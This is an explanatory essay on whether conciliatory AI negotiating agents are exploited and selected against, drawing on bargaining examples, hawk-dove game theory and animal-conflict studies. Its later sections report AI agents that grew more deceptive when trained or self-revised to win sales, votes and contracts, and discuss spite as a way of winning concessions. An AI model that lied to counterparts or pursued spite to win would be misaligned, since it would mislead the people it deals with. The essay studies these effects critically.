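# Are conciliatory AI agents exploited, and would competition remove them?

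## Conciliatory dispositions, exploitation and selection explained

A conciliatory AI agent is a program that tends to concede, forgive or avoid conflict when it deals with others on someone's behalf. Such tendencies now matter in practice because companies let software bargain for them. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone run AI negotiators that strike binding deals with suppliers, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), a trade-press report. Tougher counterparts, meaning the other parties in a bargain, game or dispute, might take advantage of a conciliatory agent. Competition might then lead firms and AI developers to replace conciliatory agents with tougher ones.

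### The buyer that splits the difference

Suppose two purchasing agents are each buying the same machine part for a different company. Each company (the agent's principal) would pay up to $140. The part costs the seller $80, so a sale creates a $60 surplus for the two sides to divide. Both agents open with a bid of $100. The soft agent then always offers the midpoint between its own bid and the seller's price. The firm agent never bids more than $110.

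At first the seller asks both agents for $120, and both pay $110, which leaves each side $30 better off. After a few deals the seller notices the soft agent's habit and asks it for $160. The midpoint is now $130, so the seller makes $50 and the soft agent's principal makes $10. Each extra $2 on the opening price earns the seller another $1, up to an opening of $180, when the soft agent pays the full $140 and its principal gains nothing. Raising the opening price doesn't work on the firm agent, which still pays $110 or leaves.

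People often split the difference when they bargain. Keniston, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining*, examined offers from seven real settings, including wholesale used cars, insurance claims, rickshaw fares and tariff talks. In all seven, bargainers favored the midpoint of the two latest offers. For example, a seller who had asked for $200 and been offered $160 would tend to counter with $180. Counterparts accepted midpoint offers more readily than offers slightly more generous to them. But the midpoint of two offers need not divide the real surplus evenly, since each side chooses its own offer. People seem to guard against extreme offers meant to shift the midpoint, since sellers proposed an even split less often after an extremely low bid.

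A high opening offer can easily sway a language model. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran 322 simulated price negotiations per condition with each of four 2024 models, and in some of them told the seller to open above its target. On a scale where 0 is the seller's lowest acceptable price and 1 is its target, this instruction raised the result for GPT-4o sellers facing GPT-4o buyers from 0.61 to 0.98. Warning the buyer about the tactic only lowered this to 0.92. Models trained to reason at length before answering resisted better. A high opening does not always work so well. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of simulated supply-chain bargaining, reports that sellers' opening offers influenced the final terms but did not determine them. The buyer that always splits the difference is an extreme case, useful mainly because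 the arithmetic is simple.

### What counts as conciliatory

A conciliatory disposition is a lasting tendency to concede, forgive or avoid conflict across many situations. One concession doesn't establish it, since hard bargainers also concede when it benefits them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) treats dispositions as something like character traits, which can be largely independent of an agent's goals and still affect how it pursues them. The two purchasing agents have the same goal, cheap parts, and differ only in disposition. Disposition is also separate from tone. Takenami's team gave their agents random personality traits, including agreeableness, and found no significant link between personality and how much a high opening price influenced the buyer.

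The word "conciliatory" covers three tendencies that people often run together:

- **Conceding in bargaining** means accepting worse terms for the sake of a deal.
- **Forgiving after a wrong** means going back to cooperation with a counterpart that has cheated, as when a buyer reorders from a supplier that once shipped defective parts.
- **Avoiding destructive conflict** means staying out of fights that burn up value, such as a lawsuit that costs more than the parts did.

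An agent can have any one of these dispositions without the others. A buyer that haggles over the last cent may still forgive a late delivery and never sue. Each disposition can also be exploited in a different way. High demands work on an agent that concedes, repeated cheating works on one that forgives, and threats work on one that will do anything to avoid a fight.

Conciliation can also be unconditional or conditional. An unconditionally conciliatory agent, such as the difference-splitter, yields whatever the other side does. A conditionally conciliatory agent starts soft and forgives readily, but resists or leaves when the other side keeps taking. Suppose the splitter's owners add a rule that it walks away from any opening above $120. A seller who knows the rule does best by asking $120 and earning $30, because asking $121 earns nothing. The agent still splits the difference, but now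 pays what the firm agent pays. This result depends on the owners knowing what a reasonable opening is, and on observability, which is how well a counterpart can tell an agent's disposition before choosing how to treat it. A seller who doesn't know about the limit may ask $160 and lose the sale for both sides.

### Losing, being exploited and being selected against

An agent loses an encounter when its counterpart comes away with more. Exploitation is narrower. It occurs when the counterpart gains by treating a soft agent more harshly than it would treat a firm one, and the soft agent ends up worse off than a firm agent would. The $130 sale meets both definitions.

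Many bad deals don't involve exploitation. In *When Agents Meet*, Venkit, Wu and colleagues at Salesforce (2026) had AI buyers and sellers negotiate ten terms of a car purchase. Sellers conceded preferred models, colors and interiors while final prices moved by less than $1,000. Telling sellers what the buyer cared about most made their results worse, and failed deals rose from 13% to 22%. The researchers attribute the lost margin to agreeableness. They may be right, but a seller can lose margin by being clumsily generous, even if the buyer presses it no harder than it would press a firm seller.

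Selection is any process that makes dispositions that score better more common, whether through copying, purchase, retraining or survival. An exploited agent can still do well under selection. Suppose some sellers have costs of $120 instead of $80. The firm agent, which holds at $110, reaches an impasse with them, meaning that the negotiation ends without a deal. The soft agent pays $130 and earns $10 for its principal. With low-cost sellers, the firm agent earns $30 and the soft agent still earns $10. The firm agent therefore earns more on average only if more than one in three sellers has low costs. Below that share, the soft agent earns more on average, even though every low-cost seller exploits it.

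Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, usually approach such problems through the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, without seeing the other's choice. The usual payoffs, with the row player's points first, are:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

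In a single round, defecting always scores higher than cooperating. It earns 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. But if both defect, they get 1 point each, less than the 3 each would get if both cooperated. In a repeated game, the same two players meet again, so each can respond to what the other did before. The continuation probability is the chance, after each round, that they will meet again.

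When a game is repeated, a program can lose every match and still finish with the highest total score. Suppose three programs play eleven-round matches against each other. One is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its counterpart's last move. The other two also copy, but they defect in the first round. When tit-for-tat meets either rival, they take turns defecting, the rival in the six odd rounds and tit-for-tat in the five even ones, so tit-for-tat loses both its matches 25 to 30. When the rivals meet each other, they defect in every round and get 11 points each. The totals are 50 for tit-for-tat and 41 for each rival.

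The best-known experiment in the field, a computer tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod began organizing in 1979, had a similar result. Fourteen scientists' programs, plus one that moved at random, played 200 rounds in every pairing. Tit-for-tat came first, with an average of 504 points per match. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) used the scores to rank the programs by matches won instead. Tit-for-tat came last, with no wins. By design, it cannot outscore any counterpart, but it never lost a match by more than five points. The program with the most wins, twelve, was eleventh on points. The two rankings were almost uncorrelated across the whole field (r = −0.10).

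So the selection criterion matters a great deal. A firm that keeps whichever purchasing agent saves it the most money over a year is counting points, while a developer that ranks its models by head-to-head victories is counting matches won and would eliminate tit-for-tat. The format matters too. Rapoport and his coauthors divided the same programs into three groups of five in every possible way, with a final among the group winners, and tit-for-tat won only 11% of these tournaments. Programs that were never the first to defect won 99.7% of them, so that trait held up much better under the new format than tit-for-tat's own lead did.

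For AI agents, selection can work in three ways:

- **Market purchase:** firms buy the agents that get them better results and drop the others.
- **Training and copying:** developers adjust a model toward behavior that scores well, then reuse what worked.
- **Developer rivalry:** AI companies that fall behind lose customers or imitate the leader, and the dispositions of their models disappear with their market share.

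Training can directly produce a hard bargainer. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a buyer with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns reward. The buyer learned to open very low and concede in small steps. In one negotiation, it had a budget of $56 and paid $30 for an item that had cost the seller $23.24, so it kept about four-fifths of the surplus.

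Whether a disposition lasts depends on whether another can invade it. A new strategy invades if it does better than the established one while still rare, and so spreads. The biologist John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy in the early 1970s. It is a strategy that no rare alternative can invade once nearly everyone uses it. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, universal cooperation is not stable, because a lone defector scores 5 while the cooperators around it score 3. Universal defection is stable, because a lone cooperator scores 0 while the defectors around it score 1. Repeated play can change this result, because players can then punish defection in later rounds.

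### Why anyone would want conciliatory AI

When both sides are tough, they can miss a deal that would benefit both. Suppose the buyer will not pay more than $110 and a new, equally stubborn seller will not take less than $120. Any price between $80 and $140 would leave both better off than no sale, but they make no deal and lose the $60 gain they could have shared. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, calls a conflict costly when there is another outcome that every agent involved would prefer. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can match people at most tasks.) War is the standard example, and Clifton's account builds on the political scientist James Fearon's work on why rational states fight.

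Clifton gives three main causes. The first is private information that a party has reason to hide. A country unsure how hard its neighbor would fight may gamble on an easy victory and end up in a war. The second is the inability to make binding promises. A country may attack a rising neighbor now because nothing can make the neighbor keep a promise of restraint later. The third is miscoordination, as with the stubborn buyer and seller, who each set a limit without knowing the other's.

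High capability doesn't automatically solve these problems. Advanced AIs might let counterparts inspect copies of themselves, or build successors designed to keep a treaty. But they may be able to start a destructive conflict before they develop those skills, and an agent in a race may not want to spend time on them. Clifton notes that better promises can even backfire by emboldening agents to commit to carrying out threats more often. Even if everyone's commitments are trustworthy, agents will sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to.

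An agent's dispositions affect the range of settlements it would accept rather than fight. According to Clifton, spite and an unwillingness to forgive shrink this range, which makes conflict from any of the three causes more likely. By the same reasoning, a conciliatory disposition widens it. The sale would have gone through if the buyer had been willing to pay up to $125.

Training may instead select against conciliatory agents. If developers keep the agents that do best relative to their opponents, an agent can gain by giving up one point to make a rival lose three, and Clifton expects that to favor spite. Hammond and colleagues worry that it could favor vengefulness, aggression and deception. They also point out that cooperation in many settings depends on someone being willing to punish defectors, which counts against agents that yield to everyone. Everyone involved benefits when a conflict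 is avoided, but the conciliatory agent's own principal bears the losses from its concessions. A company might therefore reasonably want everyone else's agents to be conciliatory but not its own.

### Four views, and what divides them

One view is that competition will remove conciliatory AI: soft agents earn less, principals notice, and developers supply something harder.

A second view is that selection will make AI agreeable. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that natural selection made living things selfish, whereas people select AI for usefulness, which makes it submissive or even sycophantic. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) uses a mathematical model to reach a more guarded conclusion. Selection can favor AI that helps people, even when helping slows its own immediate spread, if people preferentially restore helpful systems after a failure. This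 advantage can vanish if people misjudge which systems helped them, or if AI stops depending on human support. Both arguments concern how AI treats the people it serves, so an agent that is eager to please its owner could still treat the owner's suppliers ruthlessly.

A third view is that conditional conciliation can survive competition, because agents that start out conciliatory but refuse to be exploited do well with one another over long relationships. The fourth view comes from the hawk-dove game in biology, in which the harm from a fight between two aggressive animals outweighs the value of the prize. Aggression then becomes less advantageous as it spreads, so yielding survives in part of the population.

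Much of the disagreement is about how counterparts behave. One question is whether they press harder or soften when they know an agent is soft. Economists speak of strategic substitutes when toughness is the best reply to softness, and of strategic complements when softness is. It also matters whether a tough strategy (high demands, few and small concessions, and readiness to risk a breakdown) still earns more after accounting for the deals it loses, both among people and among language models. Other questions are whether people and rival programs take advantage of machines that keep cooperating, and whether pacifist societies survived next to aggressive neighbors. Soft agents do best with each other, so much also depends on assortment, the tendency of like to meet like more often than by chance.

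## The hawk-dove game and the survival of yielding strategies

In the hawk-dove game, each side in a contest either fights or gives way. Biologists devised it for animals, but it also gives a reason to expect that competition among AI agents would reduce yielding without eliminating it. How much yielding remains depends on how much harm a fight does compared with what the winner gains.

### Why animals hold back

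Male snakes of many species wrestle each other without using their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash their antlers together, but hold off when an opponent turns and exposes its side. This restraint is puzzling because winners gain mates or territory, so one might expect natural selection to produce males that fight to kill. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) asked whether restraint could benefit the individual animal. The usual explanation at the time was that it protects the species, but they thought this inadequate because selection between groups is likely to be effective only in special circumstances.

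To find out, they simulated fights between equally strong animals on a computer, with 2,000 contests for each pairing of five strategies. At each turn, an animal could use a harmless tactic, use a dangerous one or retreat. Animals gained 60 points for winning and up to 20 for the time saved by a short contest. They lost 100 for a serious injury, which each dangerous move had a 10% chance of causing. Animals that always attacked, the "hawks", averaged −19.5 points against each other. Animals that never attacked and fled from any attack, the "mice", averaged +19.5 against hawks, because they escaped quickly and unhurt. A few mice would therefore spread in a population of hawks.

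### The stable share of hawks

Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, give the simpler version that is now standard. Two animals compete for a prize worth V. A hawk fights until it wins or suffers an injury, which costs C. A dove puts on a display but retreats if the other side attacks. Two hawks each have an even chance of gaining V or losing C, while two doves each have an even chance of getting the prize without a fight. (Political scientists call the same game chicken, after two drivers who each hope the other will swerve.) The row player's average payoffs, worked out for V = 4 and C = 10, are:

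| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | (V − C)/2 = −3 | V = 4 |
| **Dove** | 0 | V/2 = 2 |

In a population of only doves, everyone earns 2. A single hawk would earn 4, so hawks spread. In a population of only hawks, everyone loses 3 on average. A single dove would earn 0, so doves spread. The population must therefore settle at a mix of hawks and doves.

Let p be the share of hawks. A hawk's average payoff is p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V, and a dove's is (1 − p)V/2. Hawks' advantage over doves is therefore (V − pC)/2, which is zero when p = V/C, or 40% here. Hawks earn more than doves and become more common when their share is below this level, and they earn less and become rarer when it is above.

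Biologists usually describe this process with the replicator equation, in which a strategy grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. For this game, the share of hawks, p, changes at a rate of p(1 − p)(V − pC)/2. When hawks make up 10% of the population, they earn 3.3 and doves earn 1.8, so the share of hawks rises. At 70%, hawks lose 0.9 while doves earn 0.6, so it falls. *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory* (Tarnita and Traulsen, 2025) describes the replicator equation as still the field's most widely used equation after half a century. But the 40% result doesn't depend on the equation's exact form. Any steady process that makes the better-earning strategy more common, including imitation and learning, leads to the same share of hawks. The result could therefore also apply to firms that copy or buy whichever agents earn more, as long as the agents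 meet at random and can't tell hawks from doves in advance.

At the stable point, hawks and doves both average 1.2. That is well below the 2 that everyone would earn if all were doves, because 16% of contests are fights between two hawks. The model explains why animals don't always fight, but Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, stresses that it still predicts much more fighting than would be good for the population.

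A higher cost of injury leads to fewer hawks and, perhaps surprisingly, to less total damage. With the prize still at 4, the model gives:

| Cost of injury (C) | Share of hawks | Contests that become fights | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 64% | 0.4 |
| 10 | 40% | 16% | 1.2 |
| 20 | 20% | 4% | 1.6 |
| 40 | 10% | 1% | 1.8 |

Doves disappear if the prize is worth more than the loss from injury. Suppose V rises to 12 while C stays at 10. Against a hawk, fighting now yields an average of 1, while retreating yields 0. A hawk that meets a dove takes the full 12, but a dove that meets a dove averages 6. Fighting therefore does better against either opponent, and the game has become a prisoner's dilemma in which fighting corresponds to defecting.

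Even when V is smaller than C, yielding can survive without any agents that consistently yield. Two animals in five could always fight while the rest always yield, or every animal could fight in 40% of its contests and yield in the others. The average payoffs are the same. In the second case no individual consistently yields, so a market could contain plenty of yielding but no conciliatory agents.

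### Testing the prediction on students

Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, tested the predicted share of hawks on students at the University of California, Santa Cruz. The prize was 12 and the cost of injury 18, so the predicted share was two-thirds. They ran eight sessions, almost all with 12 students, and each session had 20 two-minute periods. The students could switch strategy at any time, and a screen showed their current earnings and how their opponents were playing. The strategies had neutral labels, A and B.

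In half of the periods, each student played against everyone else in the session at once. The share of hawk play rose from about half to about two-thirds within seconds and stayed there. Students earned 55% of what they could have earned without fights, almost exactly as predicted. They mostly seemed to specialize, with some consistently playing hawk and others dove, though the game didn't give them different roles.

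In the other periods, the computer split the students into two groups, and each student played only against the other group. Nobody told them about the switch. The model predicts that one group will then become all hawks and the other all doves, a difference of 100 percentage points in the share of hawks. By the end of a period, the difference was typically about 60 points. There were fewer fights, so earnings rose to 77% of the maximum, but they were much less equal. If the groups had separated completely, each hawk would have earned 15 and each dove 3.

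Buyers' agents and sellers' agents resemble the two groups, because buyers deal with sellers and rarely with each other. If each side copies whatever works for it, the model predicts that one side will become tough and the other will give way, rather than that both sides will have a mixture of tough and soft agents. Yielding would survive, but the same principals would get the worse deal every time. Which side gives way might depend on little more than how the agents happened to start out. In the experiment, the random starting choices affected which group became hawkish when they put one group clearly above the two-thirds mark and the other below it.

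### Yielding until attacked

A retaliator acts like a dove until the other side attacks, then fights back. This is a simple form of conditional conciliation. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, point out that the 1973 paper was mainly about retaliation, not the two-strategy game. The idea seems to have come from Cold War theories of deterrence, which Price knew well.

With V = 4 and C = 10, retaliators don't fight each other and earn 2 on average. A hawk that arrives among them has to fight every time and loses 3 on average, so hawks can't invade. A dove earns 2, the same as the retaliators, because nobody attacks it. Selection therefore doesn't remove doves, and their numbers can drift upward by chance.

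If enough doves accumulate, hawks can return. When a share d of the population are doves and the rest are retaliators, a hawk earns dV + (1 − d)(V − C)/2, while everyone else earns V/2. The hawk does better once d exceeds C/(V + C), which is 10/14, or about 71%. Retaliators then lose an average of 3 when they meet a hawk, while doves lose nothing. The retaliators die out, leaving the original mixture of 40% hawks and 60% doves. They can't easily come back, since a lone retaliator in that mixture averages 0 while the others average 1.2. *Shifts in evolutionary balance of phenotypes under environmental changes* therefore gives the hawk-dove mixture as the stable outcome when all three strategies are available, but adds that mistakes in behavior might change the result.

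Maynard Smith and Price knew about this weakness. In their simulation, mice and retaliators both averaged 29 points in a population of retaliators. They still called the retaliator evolutionarily stable. Given that tie, however, their formal definition required retaliators to outscore mice in contests against mice, and both averaged 29 there too.

Whether soft agents build up among retaliators depends partly on the kind of aggressor present. Reckless hawks help soft agents build up, because retaliators do the fighting that drives hawks off and doves benefit without taking part. More cautious aggressors have the opposite effect. The 1973 simulation included a "prober-retaliator", which is usually peaceful but occasionally attacks, continuing if the opponent doesn't fight back and stopping if it does. Against this strategy, retaliators averaged 23.1 points and mice, the simulation's doves,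 averaged 17.2, so probing tends to eliminate the mice.

Probing is exploitation in the full sense, since a prober treats soft opponents more harshly than firm ones, while a hawk attacks everyone alike. Maynard Smith and Price calculated that probing becomes the better strategy once mice make up more than 7% of the population. The same payoffs imply that hawks would need about 48%. If mice slowly accumulate in a population of firm but friendly agents, probers should therefore appear long before hawks do.

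The simulation also has a stable outcome with no conciliatory animals. In 1975 J. S. Gale and L. J. Eaves showed that the strategies could settle into a mixture of hawks and "bullies", which attack first but retreat from anyone who fights back. Solving for this mixture with the 1973 payoffs gives about 58% hawks and 42% bullies, with an average of about 20 points each. A mouse would earn 19.5, slightly too little to spread, and a retaliator only about 11. Maynard Smith and Parker accepted the correction and concluded that the outcome depends on how a population's ancestors behaved. By the same logic, conditional conciliation might last if AI agents start out with it, yet fail to spread in a market where most agents already bully.

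People don't seem very inclined to retaliate in a one-off hawk-dove game. In *Fairness and reciprocity in the Hawk–Dove Game*, Neugebauer, Poulsen and Schram (2008) had 94 students at the University of Bari divide a sum of money in pairs. Two doves split it equally, a hawk took three-quarters against a dove, and two hawks got nothing. Each student chose a response to each of the partner's possible moves. The researchers classed 53% as playing hawk against a dove and dove against a hawk, roughly as a bully would. Another 30% always played dove, 6% always played hawk, and only 5% matched the partner's move, as a retaliator would. These students had no future encounters to consider, so the result probably understates how often people retaliate in lasting relationships.

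### Owners and newcomers

Animals can avoid most fights if they share a rule about who should give way. Under the "bourgeois" rule, an animal fights if it already holds the territory and yields if it is the newcomer. Suppose each animal is the owner half the time. Two bourgeois animals never fight, and each averages 2. A hawk among them takes the prize when it is the owner but must fight when it is the newcomer, so it averages 0.5. A dove averages 1. Both do worse than the bourgeois animals, so neither can invade, and doves can't spread by drift as they can among retaliators.

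The rule works as long as ownership is obvious to both sides, even if owners are no stronger than newcomers and have no more to gain. But the same mathematics also supports the opposite rule, in which the newcomer always wins and territories would change hands constantly.

The zoologist Nick Davies ran the best-known test near Oxford in 1976 and described it to Sridhar (2018) in *Revisiting Davies 1978*. Male speckled wood butterflies defend patches of sunlight on the forest floor, where they look for females. Davies netted an owner, waited for another male to settle in the patch, and then released the first. The newcomer won every time, even if it had been there for only a few minutes and the first male had held the patch for hours. To check that the netting hadn't weakened the owners, Davies released some onto empty patches, which they quickly took back.

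Later work undercut this result. Leimar and McNamara report field observations in which a returning owner typically won its patch back after an aerial contest. Kemp and Wiklund, in *Residency effects in animal contests*, concluded that the butterflies don't use residency as an arbitrary rule. Davies now agrees that he accepted the arbitrary-rule explanation too quickly, and suspects that owners and intruders usually differ in fighting ability. He thinks his intruders gave up because patches became vacant so often that they weren't worth a serious fight. The patches do have some value, since Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues (2007), in *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly*, found that males holding one got about twice as many matings as males without.

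Two experiments that Maynard Smith and Parker describe give the rule better support. In the first, a male baboon spent 15 minutes with an unfamiliar female while another male watched. When the watching male entered the enclosure, he didn't challenge the one already there. The researcher later reversed the males' roles, using a different female, and the male who was there first again kept the female. In the second experiment, two male swallowtail butterflies occupied the same hilltop on alternate days for two weeks. When both were released there on the same day, they had a long and damaging fight. The rule evidently fails when both sides have reason to think they are the owner, which could easily happen to two software agents working from different records.

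Grafen identifies another way the rule can break down. If territories last a long time and are rarely vacant, newcomers who respect ownership may never breed. They have almost nothing to lose by fighting, so they fight even with a small chance of winning. Grafen calls this the desperado effect. It applies to any rule that leaves the same individuals always losing, such as one that favors larger adults. A rule that favors older animals doesn't have this problem, since the young can expect their turn later. In the student experiment, fighting could not become worthwhile in this way for the group that mostly yielded, because the researchers had fixed its cost. Outside a laboratory, agents or firms that always have to give way might eventually decide fighting is worth the risk.

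### What a fight costs a program

Grafen measures the harm of losing a fight by how much it reduces an animal's expected future offspring, compared with retreating. This explains why some animals show no restraint. Newly emerged honeybee queens fight to the death because at most one can inherit the colony, and a queen that retreats can expect no offspring. In Maynard Smith and Price's simulation, hawk likewise became the best strategy when they made the payoff for retreating as low as the payoff for a serious injury.

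A software agent doesn't have offspring, but firms can keep it, buy more of it, copy it or replace it. The equivalent of C is the amount of future use an agent loses by losing a fight instead of backing down. This loss can be large even if the program isn't damaged, and repairing the program doesn't necessarily make it small.

Two features of software could reduce C, the harm from losing a fight. A developer can restore a damaged agent from a backup within minutes, and one defeat matters little to an agent with thousands of other copies at work, provided that customers don't hear about it. In the example with a prize of 4, cutting C from 10 to 5 would raise the share of hawks from 40% to 80%, and cutting it below 4 would eliminate doves. A developer about to go out of business may also have little to lose from releasing a more aggressive agent, like Grafen's desperados.

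Other features could raise the cost of fighting. A backup can't restore money the principal loses in a failed deal or a lawsuit, and the principal may switch to another agent as a result. Copies also share a reputation. If one of them ruins a valuable relationship, customers may drop them all, whereas an animal's injury doesn't harm every animal that behaves the same way. Fines would add to the cost. If copies of an aggressive agent often meet each other, they will get into more fights than random meetings would produce.

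But copying can also increase the prize. A firm that sees an agent win one large contract might use it for a thousand more. Since the share of hawks depends on V/C, a higher prize can cancel out a higher cost. Both numbers are fixed in the model, but developers and customers can change them. *Evolutionarily stable payoff matrix in hawk–dove games* (Király, Varga and colleagues, 2024) presents a version in which fighting ability also evolves, changing both the chance of winning and the cost of losing.

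More dangerous weapons don't always encourage restraint, because the harm from fighting deters aggressors only if they are likely to suffer some of it. When Maynard Smith and Price considered raising the chance of injury from a single attack from 10% to 90%, they concluded that hawks would win out, because whoever struck first would usually disable the opponent. The same might apply to a cyberattack that shuts down a rival's systems before the rival can respond.

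When two tough bargainers meet, often all they lose is the deal. Yielding then survives only if tough agents leave soft ones part of the surplus. In the earlier purchasing example, a seller took $50 of a $60 surplus and left the soft buyer $10. Suppose two soft agents would get $30 each and two tough agents would get nothing. If agents meet at random, tough and soft ones earn the same when two-thirds of all agents are tough. If tough agents instead took the whole $60 from soft ones, yielding to them would earn no more than an impasse, and soft agents would disappear. If tough agents still left $10, but every impasse also cost each side $20 in delays, the stable share of tough agents would fall to 40%.

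## The view that competition will remove conciliatory AI

In the hawk-dove game, yielding survives because fights hurt the agents that start them. People who expect competition to remove conciliatory AI assume that this harm is too small to preserve yielding among software agents. They expect tough agents to earn more, and firms to copy them too quickly for anyone to intervene. For that to happen, new agents must inherit the dispositions of successful ones, success must depend on results that toughness improves, and toughness must remain an advantage as it spreads.

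### Why AI agents would evolve

The biologist Richard Lewontin listed three conditions for natural selection, none of which requires genes: individuals differ, successors resemble their predecessors, and the differences affect how fast each kind spreads. In 2023 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that AI systems will meet all three. Firms adapt models to different jobs, so agents vary. Developers build each version from the last and imitate their rivals, so traits carry over. Customers drop products that do worse, as they dropped Internet Explorer for Chrome.

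According to this argument, agents with weaker scruples tend to win because they have more options. An agent that only has to avoid getting caught can do everything a law-abiding agent can, and it can also break the law when doing so is profitable and unlikely to be detected. The same reasoning seems to apply to conciliation. An agent that is free to threaten or walk out has more options than one that always concedes, and it can still concede when that benefits it. A cautious developer can't stop this process alone, because a less cautious one can supply the market instead.

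Hendrycks, however, was mainly worried about selfishness toward people. He expected AIs to stop reciprocating with people once people had little to offer them, but thought AIs might well reciprocate with each other. That leaves room for conciliation between agents of similar power, such as a buyer's agent and a seller's. He also listed usefulness to the customer among the traits likely to spread, and the reply that people breed AI to please them starts from this point.

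Hammond and colleagues compare training to the growth of a single organism, and the choices of developers, customers and regulators to the forces that determine which organisms survive. They separate selection from competition because agents that can't change may still compete. The amount and speed of change depend on what they call the intensity of selection, which is how quickly agents adopt their peers' successful behavior or how quickly users and developers replace agents that lack it. They expect AI to adapt faster than animals do, since developers can rewrite software almost at will and a model can change its behavior after reading a few examples.

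### How fast soft agents could disappear

Suppose half of all agents are soft and tough ones multiply 1% faster per generation, where a generation is one round of copying, purchase or retraining. The ratio of tough to soft agents starts at 1 and grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation. Soft agents fall to 10% of the total when the ratio reaches 9, which takes ln 9 / ln 1.01, or about 220 generations. With a 10% advantage, it takes about 23.

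| Tough agents' advantage | Generations for tough agents to go from 1 in 1,000 to half | From half to 90% | From 90% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 694 | 221 | 241 |
| 5% | 142 | 45 | 49 |
| 10% | 72 | 23 | 25 |

How quickly competition removes soft agents depends as much on the length of a generation as on the size of the advantage. If developers release a new model every three months, 221 generations take 55 years, and even 23 take almost six. If firms revise their agents' instructions every night, 221 generations take about seven months. A small advantage could therefore remove soft agents quickly through copied instructions while hardly changing the underlying models.

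The calculation assumes that tough agents keep the same advantage no matter how common they become. In the hawk-dove game, the advantage falls to zero when hawks reach their stable share of the population, and faster copying only gets the population there sooner.

### Why spite could spread

A tough agent has to make its threats believable. The buyer in the earlier example would pay up to $140 for a part that costs the seller $80. If the seller makes one final offer of $139, a buyer that cares only about money will accept it, because saving $1 is better than saving nothing. The seller knows this and asks for $139.

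Now suppose the buyer also dislikes seeing the seller gain, and counts each dollar of the seller's profit as a 50-cent loss of its own. At $120, the buyer saves $20, but the seller's $40 profit counts as a $20 loss and cancels the saving, so the buyer refuses any higher price. A seller who knows this will ask for no more than $120, so the buyer doesn't have to refuse the sale, and its principal saves $20 instead of $1.

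*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* describes this as spite serving as a commitment device. It defines a spiteful agent as one that sometimes wants to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself, which includes vengeful agents. Training could favor spite because counterparts give in more readily to an agent that seems willing to accept losses from a fight. A model might also learn spite by imitating people who retaliate even when they gain nothing from it.

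The advantage fades when both sides are spiteful. If the seller resents the buyer's savings at the same rate, it will refuse anything below $100, and the range of acceptable prices shrinks from $80–$140 to $100–$120. If each side counts every dollar the other gains as a dollar lost, the only acceptable price is $110, and with any more spite no deal is possible. Spite also helps the buyer only if the seller knows about it. A seller who doesn't know will ask for $139, and the buyer will refuse.

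Spite can also benefit an agent directly, as with Clifton's agent that gives up one point to make a rival lose three. If an agent's score is its lead over its rivals' average, this raises its score by two points when it has one rival, half a point when it has two, and nothing when it has three. A race between two leading developers would therefore reward this kind of harm more than a marketplace with hundreds of sellers.

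*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* proposes selecting models on their own scores instead of their rank. Counterparts might then offer worse deals to AIs that seem less spiteful. According to the essay, this effect is likely to be small, because counterparts often won't know how spiteful an AI is or will already have committed to their demands. But if that is right, spite wouldn't win many concessions, which also weakens the argument that it would be selected as a commitment device.

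### Training agents to win over an audience

Several of the experiments behind this view measured deception, which is a different trait from toughness. The firm buyer that never bids more than $110 can be honest about its limit, and a soft agent can lie, for instance by hiding a late delivery to avoid an argument. If competition produces AI agents that lie, that is evidence that it can worsen an AI's dispositions, but conciliatory agents could still thrive.

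El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write competing sales pitches for electronics. Twenty simulated customers with different personalities chose between the pitches, and the researchers trained each model on its winning pitches. They did the same with campaign statements for simulated voters and posts for simulated social media users. They told the models to stay truthful.

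After one form of training, Llama's sales pitches beat those of the untrained model 56% of the time, and the share that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. Real people also preferred the trained model's descriptions, in 520 of 925 choices. In the other two settings, disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, and both models wrote campaign statements with more disinformation.

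Harmful content rose in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm, but the increases didn't closely follow success. Qwen's misleading pitches went from 0.91% to 1.43% under a method that barely helped it sell, while Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate. The abstract's best-known figures, a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, come from two different training methods, and the one that raised sales by 6.3% raised deception by 5.7%. The study supports the premise that rewarding competitive success can change traits nobody meant to change. It doesn't test conciliation, because the models had no counterpart to concede to.

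Deception can also increase without any retraining. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had AI agents bid against each other for contracts in 50 scenarios. The client, another AI, chose a winner from the bidders' statements alone and couldn't check their abilities. Each agent could then reflect on the result and rewrite its own instructions. Where the rules allowed deception, these revisions raised one model's win rate from 12% to 56%, and it lied more often.

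Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, which goes further than their evidence. Each agent rewrote its instructions only once, and the experiment didn't test whether a few honest bidders could spread among liars. Honesty also had little room to decline, since agents told at least one falsehood in 80% or more of sessions before any rewriting. Bidders faced no penalty for winning work they couldn't do.

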